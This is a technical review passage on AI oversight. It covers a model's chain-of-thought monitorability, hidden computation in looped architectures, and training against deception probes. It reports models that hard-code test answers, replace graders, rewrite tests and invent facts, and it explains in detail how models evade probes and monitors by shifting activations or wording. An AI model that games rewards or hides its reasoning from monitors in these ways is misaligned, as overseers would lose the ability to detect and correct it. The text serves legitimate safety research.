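OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the tests. Once Astra has finished a task, OpenAI puts a question about Astra's behaviour to a separate monitor model. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. In some tests, the researchers add a hint to the task and ask whether it influenced the answer. In others, they ask which steps Astra took or whether its code exploits the reward. The score reflects both the cases the monitor catches and the harmless ones it correctly clears.

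Monitors that saw only the chain did worse with Astra than with Sol at most chain lengths. Most of the gap came from Astra's shorter chains, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and were sometimes empty. In several tests, but not all, the gap largely closed when both models wrote longer chains. On one set of health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its chains gave reasons that looked independent of it. Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. Across all the tests, monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, while monitors that saw everything generally did worse. In separate tests, Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to avoid detection.

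The UK AI Security Institute found that, without writing any reasoning, Astra had an even chance of solving maths problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. It also found that Astra followed instructions about the form of its chain of thought on 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. A chain of thought is weaker evidence of how a model reached an answer if the model can shape the text at will. Astra's chains were compressed but generally understandable, though they contained more phrases of unclear meaning than before.

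These results fit the account of why written reasoning is informative. The more of a calculation a model can do in a single pass through its layers, the less of it has to appear in the text. The results do not establish that rewards caused the decline. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant reward acted directly on the chain, and quite confident that changes in the architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain. But that control grew during reward-based training, unlike in earlier models, and it was correlated with the ability to work without written reasoning.

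Pachocki suggests that rewarding a model's messages could indirectly change its reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, argues that the decline is too large to be explained by general progress alone. It notes that in an earlier OpenAI study, reward-based training made chains harder for a model to control. It suggests several possible causes, including accidental pressure on the chain and training text that describes how AI companies monitor reasoning. Distinguishing between them would require training runs that vary one factor at a time. OpenAI says it is still investigating the causes.

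### Hidden computation between words

Another suspected cause is recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs the same group of layers several times before it writes each token. Coconut passes a vector from one position in the sequence to the next, while a looped model repeats its computation at a single position. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that OpenAI uses the method in part of Astra. Several experts told him they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

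Looping does not by itself remove the written chain of thought. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, compares looping to adding ordinary layers, which also run before the model produces the next token. More loops may reduce the number of reasoning tokens a model needs, but so may making the model larger. Pachocki put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes that figure as reassuring but gives two reasons for caution. First, developers might be able to increase the number of loops later with little or no retraining. Second, in earlier experiments, a model needed only about 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the problems it could solve without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the length by about six. The post describes the exact number as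 uncertain and says repeated layers would probably help less than new ones.

Researchers have not agreed on a limit for how much hidden computation is acceptable. Under one proposal quoted in the post, a model reasons mainly in text if information never goes through more than 100,000 sequential operations without passing through words. A pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 sequential operations, so the proposal would allow roughly 250 passes between words. Geoffrey Irving, also quoted in the post, objects that a limit on depth means little unless it is very low.

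Limiting the number of loops per token may not limit the reasoning in a whole answer. A transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a memory called the KV cache, and each layer normally reads only the results from the same depth. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* considers looped models in which early loops can read results from later loops at previous tokens. With four loops per token, a calculation could then run through 400 sequential loops over 100 tokens, even if the tokens themselves were filler. This argument concerns a class of designs and is not a finding about Astra.

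### Reading the vectors

Hao and colleagues tried to read Coconut's thoughts by converting them into words, as if the model were about to write a token. On a maths problem, the first thought often corresponded to intermediate values in the calculation. On the logic puzzles, they ended latent mode early and looked at which concept the model would name next. In one example, the model gave its highest probability, 0.33, to "lempus" after one thought. After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from a different first step. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a breadth-first search, in which the model keeps several paths open and gradually drops the bad ones.

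The survey *The Latent Space* (2026) accepts this interpretation, but *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) finds that it does not hold for most ways of producing latent thoughts. (Superposition here means holding several candidate solutions in one vector, not storing more features than neurons.) The study compares vectors made by averaging token embeddings, a pretrained model fine-tuned to reason in vectors, and a model trained with latent thoughts from the start. Only the last showed signs of holding several solutions at once. In the other two cases, the candidates collapsed into one or the model found a shortcut. Hao and colleagues also report that a model with no continuous thoughts reached 95.5% on the same puzzles, which weakens the search account.

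*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It reports causal evidence, in models of up to 8 billion parameters, that the vectors have identifiable meanings and that researchers can steer the reasoning by changing them. This is stronger evidence than decoding a vector into plausible words, since a vector can contain information that doesn't affect the answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), a study of Coconut and CODI, makes this distinction in its title. Even successful steering shows only that one part of a vector influences the answer, and the vector may carry other information.

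*Ulterior Motives* (2026), which studies how to detect misaligned reasoning in such models, notes that continuous thoughts have no inherent interpretation as text. A monitor has to learn from examples what the vectors mean, whereas with written reasoning it can start from the ordinary meanings of the words, though it still has to check whether the model used them that way.

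## A probe as a loss and a probe as a reward

A probe that detects deception from a model's activations can serve as a monitor after training. Developers can also use its score during training to discourage deception. Researchers disagree about whether to train on such scores, and the answer depends partly on how the score is used to update the model.

The simplest probe is linear. It computes a score z = w·h + b from an activation vector h, using a fixed weight vector w and a constant b. The score is positive when the probe detects the property.

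### Where the gradient goes

Let r(y) be the ordinary reward for a sampled output y, s(y) the probe's score on the model's activations for that output, and c the weight of the penalty. The goal is a high average of

J = E[r(y) − c s(y)].

The model's weights affect J in two ways. They determine how likely each output is, and they also determine the activations that the probe reads. As with chains of thought and answers, the product rule gives one term for each:

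∇J = E[(r(y) − c s(y)) ∇ log p(y)] − c E[∇s(y)].

The left-hand term is the policy gradient with a penalised reward, which changes only how likely the outputs are. A probe in the reward uses only this term. The right-hand term differentiates the score through the probe and into the activations, so it changes how the network represents a given text. A probe loss uses this term, usually together with another loss that preserves the model's abilities.

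For a linear probe, the derivative of the score z with respect to the activations h is the weight vector w, so backpropagation gives the direction in which to move the activations to lower the score. Moving them may be much easier than changing the model's behaviour. Suppose a single activation h is 0 on honest answers and 2 on reward hacks, and the probe's score is z = h − 1. A common loss is max(0, 1 + z), which is 0 for the honest answers and 2 for the hacks. If training lowers h by 2 on every text, the loss on hacks also falls to 0. If the next layer adds the 2 back, no output changes. The probe then flags neither kind of answer, even though the model hacks as often as before and its activations separate the two kinds just as clearly.

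Now put the probe in the reward. Suppose the model gives an honest answer and a reward hack equally often:

| | Honest answer | Reward hack |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Advantage without the probe | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Probe score | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Task reward minus probe score | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Advantage with the probe | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The average reward is 0.8 without the probe and 0.3 with it. Subtracting the probe's score reverses the sign of both advantages, so training now makes the honest answer more likely. With a penalty weight of c, the honest answer earns 0.6 − 0.1c and the hack earns 1.0 − 0.9c, so the honest answer earns more only if c is above 0.5.

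*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a probe penalty under a policy gradient gives a model an incentive to write different text, but not to write the same text with different activations.

### Selecting among answers the model already gives

According to a 2026 argument, this difference makes using a probe as a reward much safer than using it as a loss. Reward-based training selects among outputs that the model already produces. If the probe is accurate at the start, nearly all low-scoring outputs are honest rather than hacks that the probe missed. Training should therefore reinforce real changes in behaviour first.

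Using the earlier numbers, suppose that 50 of 100 samples are honest answers and 50 are hacks, and that the probe mistakenly gives one hack a score of 0.1. After the penalty, each honest answer gets a reward of 0.5, each of the 49 caught hacks gets 0.1, and the missed hack gets 0.9. The average is 0.308, so each honest answer has an advantage of +0.19 and the missed hack has one of +0.59. The missed hack has the larger advantage, but the 50 honest answers together receive about 94% of the total positive weight.

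But each missed hack gets three times as much reinforcement as an honest answer. Once the caught hacks have disappeared, if honest answers outnumber missed hacks by 50 to 1, the average reward is 0.508. Honest answers then have a slightly negative advantage, so training reinforces only the missed hacks.

*No, detached linear probes won't save us*, a post about *The Obfuscation Atlas*, objects to the theoretical result. It argues that even if a probe missed only one lie in 10,000 samples, long training could find that lie and reinforce it, just as reward-based training finds solutions that the original model would almost never write. It also argues that the experiments look good because the training was short.

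A reply in the comments returns to the rotation symmetry of the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream would change what the probe reads but not the policy (the probabilities of the outputs), so the policy gradient does not push the model towards such a rotation.

The theoretical result and the objection largely address different questions, since the result concerns the direction of each update and the objection concerns the cumulative effect of many. Training a model to write different text can also change its activations as a side effect. In an earlier experiment, Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for the outputs that a probe was meant to catch. About 30% of the drop in detection remained when the original and trained models processed identical text, even though no gradient had passed through the probe.

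### The Obfuscation Atlas experiments

Gupta and Jenner's models had no honest way to earn a high reward. Taufeeque and colleagues, who work with the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, wanted a more realistic setting in which reward hacking arises on its own. Their models write Python functions and earn a reward for passing tests, but they can see a test case and write its expected answer directly into the code. A penalty on length makes hard-coding the answer the most rewarding strategy. The researchers then subtract a deception probe's score from the reward.

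Some of the models stayed honest. Others kept hard-coding, but the probe stopped detecting it because either their activations or their text had changed.

The outcome depended on the weight of the probe penalty and the strength of KL regularisation, a second penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. When both were high enough, training could produce honest versions of all four models in the study. These honest versions passed the tests as often as models trained without an incentive to hack.

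The example with 100 samples suggests why both settings matter. With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy with the highest overall objective has a simple form:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β),

where p₀ is the original model's probability and R is the reward after the probe penalty. Applying this to the 50 honest answers, 49 detectable hacks and one undetected hack gives:

| Probe weight c | KL strength β | Honest answers | Hacks the probe catches | Hacks the probe misses |
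|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 12% | 86% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 78% | 10% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 87% | 0% | 13% |

Doubling the probe's weight nearly eliminates the hacks that the probe catches but has no effect on those it misses. Only the KL penalty limits these, because the original model rarely wrote them. This implies that the penalty would help much less if the original model often wrote hacks that the probe misses. A strong KL penalty can also prevent a model from learning new skills, although Taufeeque and colleagues found settings that avoided this on their tasks.

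### Representations that drift without a probe penalty

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that reward-based training changed how models represented hard-coding, whether or not the reward included a probe. They used general deception probes trained on non-coding examples. A probe's AUC is the chance that it scores a random deceptive answer higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. During training without a probe penalty, the AUC fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. Adding the penalty did not make the representations change more.

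A new probe trained on hard-coded answers reached an AUC of 1.00, so the information was still present. The models had apparently stopped representing hard-coding as deceptive. The share of their responses that called hard-coding acceptable also rose, from 10–40% to 45–65%. A general probe can therefore fail because the model no longer represents the behaviour as an instance of the concept that the probe detects.

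Drift can also move all the scores past the cutoff while keeping their order, as in the example where h fell by 2. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of when reward-based training teaches a model to bluff, fitted a probe before training to detect whether the answer to a problem can be derived, with a positive score meaning that it can. In ten runs that collapsed, the unchanged probe still ranked the problems well after training, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. But its average score was now +2 to +13 on problems whose answer could not be derived and +22 to +27 on the others, so both averages were above the cutoff.

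This matters less when the probe is part of a reward. If all the outputs for a prompt score 5 points higher, their average also rises by 5 points and the advantages stay the same. It matters more for a monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed score, or for a penalty that applies only above a threshold.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) seems at first to contradict the findings on drift. Wu and Tang computed a "shortcut" direction in two models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, using pairs of sentences unrelated to code. One sentence in each pair described an easy but illegitimate solution and the other did not, and the direction was the average difference between the model's activations on the two. When they recomputed it after reward-based training, its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.99, even in models that had learned to rewrite their own tests. The direction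 also separated hacks from other answers with an AUC of 0.97.

The two results can both be true. Wu and Tang showed that general sentences about shortcuts kept their representation, but a particular coding trick could still shift along that direction. The trick apparently stayed in place in their experiments and shifted in those of Taufeeque and colleagues. The two studies used different models, concepts and hacks, so it is unclear why their results differed. One response to drift is to run the probes on activations from a frozen copy of the original model. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* does this, using probes to reward a model for avoiding false claims.

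Wu and Tang also used the direction as a penalty. For each output they standardised the shortcut score within the group of outputs for the same prompt, which gives a value v, and replaced the reward r with

r − α × max(v, 0).

Outputs with below-average scores get no bonus, because otherwise a model could earn extra reward by lowering a score that was already low. Wu and Tang report that this method suppressed hacking more robustly than removing the shortcut direction from the activations while the model wrote its answers.

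### How accurate a probe has to be

A benchmark from December 2025 compared several ways to prevent reward hacking in one coding environment. The model, Qwen3-4B, solved programming problems, but a flaw in the environment let it replace the function that graded its answers. It learned to do this after roughly 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of training, it hacked about 79% of the test problems and tried to replace the grader on another 14% despite giving a correct answer. Before training, it had almost never done either.

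The researchers tested a penalty, which lowers the reward of outputs that a monitor flags, and screening, which leaves flagged outputs out of the update. They ran each setting three times. With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced hacking to almost zero and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Screening was weaker because attempts to replace the grader kept becoming more common when the answer was also correct, whereas a penalty actively discourages hacks and may also discourage related behaviour.

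The linear probe classified only about 80% of outputs correctly during training, yet using it as a penalty eliminated hacking in every run. With a perfect monitor that the researchers had deliberately degraded to 90% accuracy, hacking still averaged 15%, because the model learned to hack in one of the runs.

Simple arithmetic explains the failed run. An output earned 0.5 for the right format and another 3 if it passed the tests. A hack that the monitor caught earned 0.5, while one that it missed earned 3.5. If the monitor misses one hack in ten, the average hack earns

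0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

This is more than the 0.5 for an honest but wrong answer, so hacking is still the better strategy on problems that the model can't solve. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would lower the average to −0.1 and make hacking worse than a wrong answer. But a larger penalty also does more harm when the monitor flags an honest solution.

The researchers suggest that the probe may also detect early signs of hacking before the hack occurs. Another possible explanation is that overall accuracy is the wrong measure, because it combines missed hacks with false alarms. A monitor could be wrong 20% of the time and still miss almost no hacks. Results from the third monitor, a language model that judged the answers, support this explanation. It was right only about half the time during training but caught 85–95% of the hacks, and using it as a penalty still gave some protection.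 However, its false alarms caused the model being trained to learn less about programming.

One of the probe runs with screening did learn to hack. In runs that ended in hacking, monitors lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy during training, while in the other runs accuracy fell only slightly or rose. The researchers had too few runs to tell whether the hacking caused the loss of accuracy.

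*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar success with a larger model, Qwen3-8B. The penalty uses activations that the model already computes while writing code, so it requires no extra run of the model. Strong penalties reduced the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%. The model retained its honest, correct solutions, and the probe remained accurate as the model changed.

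Jiang and colleagues attribute part of the probe's accuracy to its labels. Suppose a model deletes one failing test, but another still fails. If the probe's training data counts only successful hacks, this attempt is labeled "not a hack", although training should discourage it too. On problems where the model could edit the tests, probes and other detectors trained only on successful hacks ranked attempts with an AUC between 0.13 and 0.65. Those trained on attempts reached at least 0.96.

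The probes in the benchmark and in *HACKTRACE* were trained on examples of the same kind of hacking that they were later used to penalise. Taufeeque and colleagues' general deception probes had to detect a behaviour that was not in their training examples, which is harder. So the most impressive reductions apply to hacks that developers already know about and can label.

### A probe as the only reward

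In all these experiments, the tests provided most of the reward and the probe only corrected it. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student course report, removed the tests from the reward. The model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, solved number puzzles like those in Ward and colleagues' routing experiment. A linear probe predicted from the model's activations whether its solution was correct, with an AUC of 0.98.

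Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from 16 finished attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But when the probe score was the only reward, the model learned to raise it without solving the problems. Over 100 training steps, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. The same thing happened in a second run, which started from a weaker model. Its probe score also reached 0.99, and its accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

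The timing in the first run fits the argument about selection. Accuracy stayed within five points of its starting value for about 40 steps, then fell sharply. Choosing the best of 16 attempts applies the probe once to outputs the model would have written anyway, whereas training applies it repeatedly to outputs that earlier training steps have already shaped. Over time, the few outputs that the probe scores too highly become typical.

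Yeung and Ramaswamy used a policy gradient, so no gradient passed through the probe, although they describe the cause as the model's "gradient access" to it. Their experiment therefore shows that keeping a probe out of backpropagation is not enough to make it a safe target. Their KL penalty was also weak.

They prevented the collapse by multiplying the probe score by the score from an exact checker. The checker gave a wrong answer at most 0.1, so its reward could not exceed 0.1 even with a perfect probe score. Accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for training on the checker alone, but the difference is not reliable.

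The students also tested whether the collapse had changed the role the probe's direction played in the network. They added this direction to the activations and compared the effect with that of adding a random direction. Before training on the probe, the difference in accuracy was between −7 and +2 points, depending on the strength of the addition. Afterwards it reached +8 points at one strength. They interpret this as a sign that the model had begun to use the direction, but with only about 100 test cases the change could be due to chance. The experiment covers only one task and a very small model.

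### Retraining the probe

If training moves the activations, developers can fit a new probe to the changed model. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested how well this works after two kinds of training. They asked Gemma-3-1B, which had received no alignment training, to respond to toxic online comments.

One method was preference training with DPO. The model wrote five answers to each comment, and the answers with the lowest and highest toxicity scores from the probe were used as the preferred and rejected answers. No gradient passed through the probe. The other method was supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments, with the probe's toxicity estimate added to the loss and differentiated through the activations. The table shows the AUC of three kinds of probe after training. Held-out probes were fitted before training but not used in it.

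| Training | Toxic answers | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier chooses | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chooses | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes choose | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| SFT, no probe in the loss | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| SFT, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
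| SFT, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Before training, 22–23% of the answers were toxic. DPO with probes reduced this substantially and left toxicity easy to detect. With the probe loss, the share of toxic answers was only three points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of three answers in a test of 100.

The row for a single probe in the loss shows the same kind of shift as the example, but smaller. The probe used in training was slightly less accurate than it was after ordinary fine-tuning, but a retrained probe did as well as any. Wehner and Fritz conclude that developers who can retrain a probe don't need a large collection of them.

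They suggest that DPO with probes preserved detectability because the model had to keep the features that distinguish the better answer from the worse one. Neither version of DPO had a gradient through the probe, so the absence of one can't explain the advantage over the text classifier. Retraining the probes after DPO with the classifier also failed to help, as the new probes were worse than the old ones. Each setting had only one run, so some of these differences may be noise.

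A probe loss can work much better if the probe is updated as the model changes. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models that complied with harmful requests. Each model wrote answers, a probe scored its activations, and the researchers backpropagated the score through the model. A KL term limited changes in its responses to ordinary requests.

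With a fixed probe, the loss fell to zero while the score for harmful answers stayed above 0.40. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had crossed the probe's boundary together but remained separable, as in the example with a single activation. When the researchers refitted the probe after every update, the answers became much less harmful. In the example, a refitted probe would have the score z = h + 1 after the shift, so the loss on hacks would return to its original value of 2.

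The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of 16 linear probes. New probes still detected dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98–0.99 and harmfulness with an AUC of 0.85–0.90, close to the values before training.

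A probe loss penalises an unwanted property but does not specify what a good answer looks like, and this weakness showed in the answers to harmful requests. At most 1% of them were explicit refusals. The models often reinterpreted the request as something harmless, and a large share of the answers was disrupted text, especially from Mistral 7B. In the dishonesty experiment, the answers remained coherent. Training was brief, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for dishonesty, so models trained for longer might still learn to evade a probe that keeps adapting.

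Refitting made a large difference here, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that retraining their probes during reward-based training had little effect on how often models became honest. This may be because the gradient reaches the activations differently. A probe loss pushes the activations directly across a fixed boundary, and refitting the probe stops them from evading it this way. A policy gradient does not push them directly across the boundary, so a new probe helps only if it catches hacks that the old one missed.

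Every new probe also needs labelled examples from the changed model or texts whose labels remain valid for it. A text classifier can supply labels for toxicity, and extra tests can supply them for hard-coded answers. Labelling deception requires knowing what the model believes. New probes trained on other examples of lying reached an AUC of only about 0.7 on the honesty test, both before and after training.

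## Keeping the internal reading out of the learner's reach

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, gave the best-known objection to training on readings of a model's internals. He argued that training a model against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly makes its thoughts more aligned and partly makes its unaligned thoughts harder to detect. In 2025, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called training with interpretability tools "the Most Forbidden Technique". The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He accepts the argument but thinks some designs avoid the problem.

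*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, a forum post, compares training against an interpretability tool to natural selection. Suppose each round of ordinary training produces ten new bad behaviours, and the tool catches nine, which the developers train away. After ten rounds, ten bad behaviours remain, and the tool detects none of them.

A model can escape a probe by changing either its activations or its text, as in the experiments of Taufeeque and colleagues. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) call these representation evasion and semantic evasion in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Most proposals for making this kind of training safe try to prevent representation evasion by separating what the probe reads from what training can change.

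### Reading a frozen copy

In February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published a method called Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR). Its reward probes read the activations of a copy of the original model whose weights never change. The copy processes the text that the model in training has written. The weights in training can therefore affect the score only by changing the text. In the earlier example, a single activation h was 0 on honest answers and 2 on reward hacks, and the probe's score was h − 1. Training can change a hack in two ways:

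| Answer | Probe on the model in training | Probe on the frozen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Hack before training | 1 | 1 |
| Same text, activation lowered by 2 | −1 | 1 |
| New wording that the probe misjudges | −1 | −1 |

Training against a probe on a frozen copy doesn't reward the model for shifting its activations, but it can still reward wording that the probe misjudges. Such a probe is in effect a text classifier built from a model's internals, much like the reward models that developers already use. It can't read what the trained model was computing when it wrote the text, so if that model has learned a fact that the copy hasn't and lies about it, the probe may be unable to detect the lie.

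Goodfire used RLFR to reduce hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model makes up, in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The model answered questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, then marked the claims in the answers as supported or false. Goodfire trained probes on these labels and on Gemini's grades of attempted corrections. The pipeline works as follows:

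1. A probe finds the parts of an answer that make a checkable claim.
2. Another probe estimates whether each claim is false.
3. When that probe flags a claim, the model receives a separate prompt asking it to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and it writes a short text that does so.
4. One of two reward probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, scores this text from the frozen copy's activations.

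The training program multiplies the probe's score by two ratings from the original model, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. Garbled text therefore gets a low reward even if the probe scores it highly. Another term keeps the ratio of corrections to retractions at about 60 to 40, because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it and the model might otherwise learn only to retract. Calculating the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Goodfire estimates that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

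### What the 58% consists of

The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but this figure describes the whole system, including the probes that watch the model while it writes. The system also generates 32 versions of each correction or retraction and uses the probes to choose one. Goodfire divides the reduction into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Size |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10% |
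| Corrections inserted into an answer improve the text that follows | 35% |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the claims they address | 12.5% |

For every 100 hallucinations from the original model, the trained model produces about 90 without the probes, and the full system leaves about 42. Much of the largest part of this reduction also comes from the system's setup. When Goodfire gave the original model the same monitoring and inserted its corrections, their effect on later text already reduced hallucinations by 24.9%. When no corrections were inserted into the answers, the trained system reduced hallucinations by 31% in total.

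After training, the model's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before, so its improvement did not come from making fewer claims. Its scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks stayed within about one point of the original model's, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by two points.

The reward probes also still worked on the trained model. When Goodfire used them to choose the best of 32 corrections, the success rate was nearly the same whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model. The probes that detect false claims, which were not part of the reward, flagged 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false. Of the hallucinations these probes caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36%, and handled the remaining 42% badly.

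Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing its representations. But with the frozen copy, changing representations earned no reward, so the experiment could not compare the two under equal pressure. It does show that 360 steps of training did not change these representations as a side effect. This was not guaranteed, since the deception probes of Taufeeque and colleagues lost much of their accuracy even when training did not use them.

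The evaluation also has a weakness, because Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final measurements, using the same prompts and tools. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, the probes could learn to reward it and the evaluation would not detect it. Goodfire checked the labels by hand to reduce this risk. Tests by other groups are more important because Goodfire sells a platform for guiding the training of models with interpretability.

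### Tests by other groups

Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, used the frozen-copy method for a different purpose, training a model to write practice problems that another model, the solver, would solve in one to three of eight attempts. Running the solver on every new problem takes a lot of compute, so they used a probe on a frozen copy of the problem writer to predict the result. One of them works at Goodfire and helped develop RLFR, so the study is only partly independent.

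The final evaluation used real attempts by the solver instead of the probe. The share of coding problems in the target range rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a solver with 3 billion parameters, and from 5.3% to 12.6% for one with 7 billion. But the problem writer also ended up writing about a single topic. Training with several probes and using their lowest score as the reward reduced this narrowing, and the share in the target range was still 86% higher than before training. Freezing the copy therefore did not stop the model from narrowing its text to suit a particular probe.

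Wong and colleagues applied probes to the model being trained instead of a frozen copy, because they consider this more realistic for large-scale use. They ran each setting ten times on Qwen3-4B. In one environment, the model could pass programming tests by replacing the test function, as in the same team's benchmark from December 2025. In that benchmark, the penalty had worked when the probe was trained on this trick. In the new study, they trained the main probe on reward hacking in other kinds of tasks, and most runs ended in hacking despite the penalty.

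In every run with a probe penalty, the model first learned hacks that the probe would have missed in the original model. Its activations shifted only after hacking had become common. A frozen copy would have blocked that shift, but the model was already evading the probe by then.

The researchers measured the shift by giving the same text to the original and trained models and comparing the probe's scores, which run from 0 to 1. The trained model's scores were 0.24 lower on average. This conflicts with what Taufeeque and colleagues found, which was that a probe penalty in the reward did not add to representational change. When Wong and colleagues left flagged answers out of training instead of penalising them, the activations did not shift, although some models still learned to hack. So the penalty is a more likely cause of the shift than reward-based training in general.

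A probe can also suppress a behaviour while becoming less useful as a monitor. The team trained a new probe on hacks from three earlier runs and used it as a penalty. It suppressed hacking both in repeats of those runs and in runs with the training data in a different order. The activations did not shift in the repeated runs, but the probe's scores fell by 0.32 on average with the new data order.

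The biography environment is closer to Goodfire's task. The model wrote short biographies and earned rewards for detail, accuracy and quality. It learned to invent facts because the extra detail raised its reward more than the lost accuracy lowered it. A simple probe penalty did not help, and an improved version reduced hallucinations by only 9%. The probe had caught 68% of the false claims in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reward-based training. With better settings, a language model that judged the answers suppressed the hallucinations completely.

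This experiment did not replicate RLFR's setup. Its biography reward encouraged invented detail, whereas Goodfire's rewarded only good corrections and retractions. Goodfire also trained its probes on the model's own answers. But the result shows that a probe that misses most new false claims is a poor guide even when it reads a frozen copy's activations. In the coding environment, artificial monitors with random errors worked at least as well as real ones of the same or higher accuracy, since a model can learn to exploit a consistent blind spot but not random mistakes.

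### Updating desires but not beliefs

A frozen copy never learns, so it gradually becomes outdated. Byrnes proposes reading the learner's current thoughts but preventing the resulting reward from changing them. He takes the idea from human compassion. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so something in the brain must convert that belief into a reward signal.

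In Byrnes's simplified model of the brain, beliefs and desires are separate. Beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong. Desires assign a value to each plan, based on what the person believes about it, and change in response to rewards. An interpretability tool could then read the beliefs and affect the reward, but the reward would update only the desires, so training would not directly make beliefs harder for the tool to read.

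Suppose the beliefs about a plan consist of three numbers: how well it completes the task, how much deception the tool can see, and how much deception it cannot see. The desires give each number a weight, and the value of a plan is the weighted sum. At first only completing the task counts, so the weights are 1, 0 and 0. Penalties for visible deception then change the weights to 1, −1 and 0:

| Plan | Beliefs | Value at first | Value after the penalties |
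|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Deceptive, visible to the tool | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Deceptive, invisible to the tool | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The penalties make honesty a better option for the learner than deception the tool can detect, and the tool can still read the learner's belief that the detectable plan is deceptive. But if the learner ever finds a way to deceive that the tool can't detect, that option will be better for it than either honesty or detectable deception.

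Byrnes added this problem to his post as a correction on 13 February 2026. The reward would reinforce any undetectable form of deception that arose by chance, though it would not create one. A partly hidden plan could also earn a slightly higher reward and lead the learner step by step to a fully hidden one. He still considers the design worth studying and less obviously doomed than the usual setup, but he does not claim it would make a superintelligent system safe.

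Language models pose a more basic difficulty because they have no known division between beliefs and desires. The same weights help a model represent the world and choose what to write, and a policy-gradient update can change all of them. In the discussion of the post, one participant suggested using gradient routing so that rewards based on a model's internals would update only the weights responsible for desires. The participant acknowledged that such weights may not exist and that it is unclear how to create them without making the model less capable.

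### Choosing what an update teaches

Developers could use a reading to decide which parts of an update to keep, instead of turning it into a score. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls this approach intentional design. Its example is a text in which someone solves a maths problem while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts would teach a model to do both.

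To separate the lessons, Goodfire divides the gradient among the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream, dᵢ the direction of feature i, and aᵢ the feature's activation. The feature's share of the update is the average over the text of

aᵢ × (dᵢ · g).

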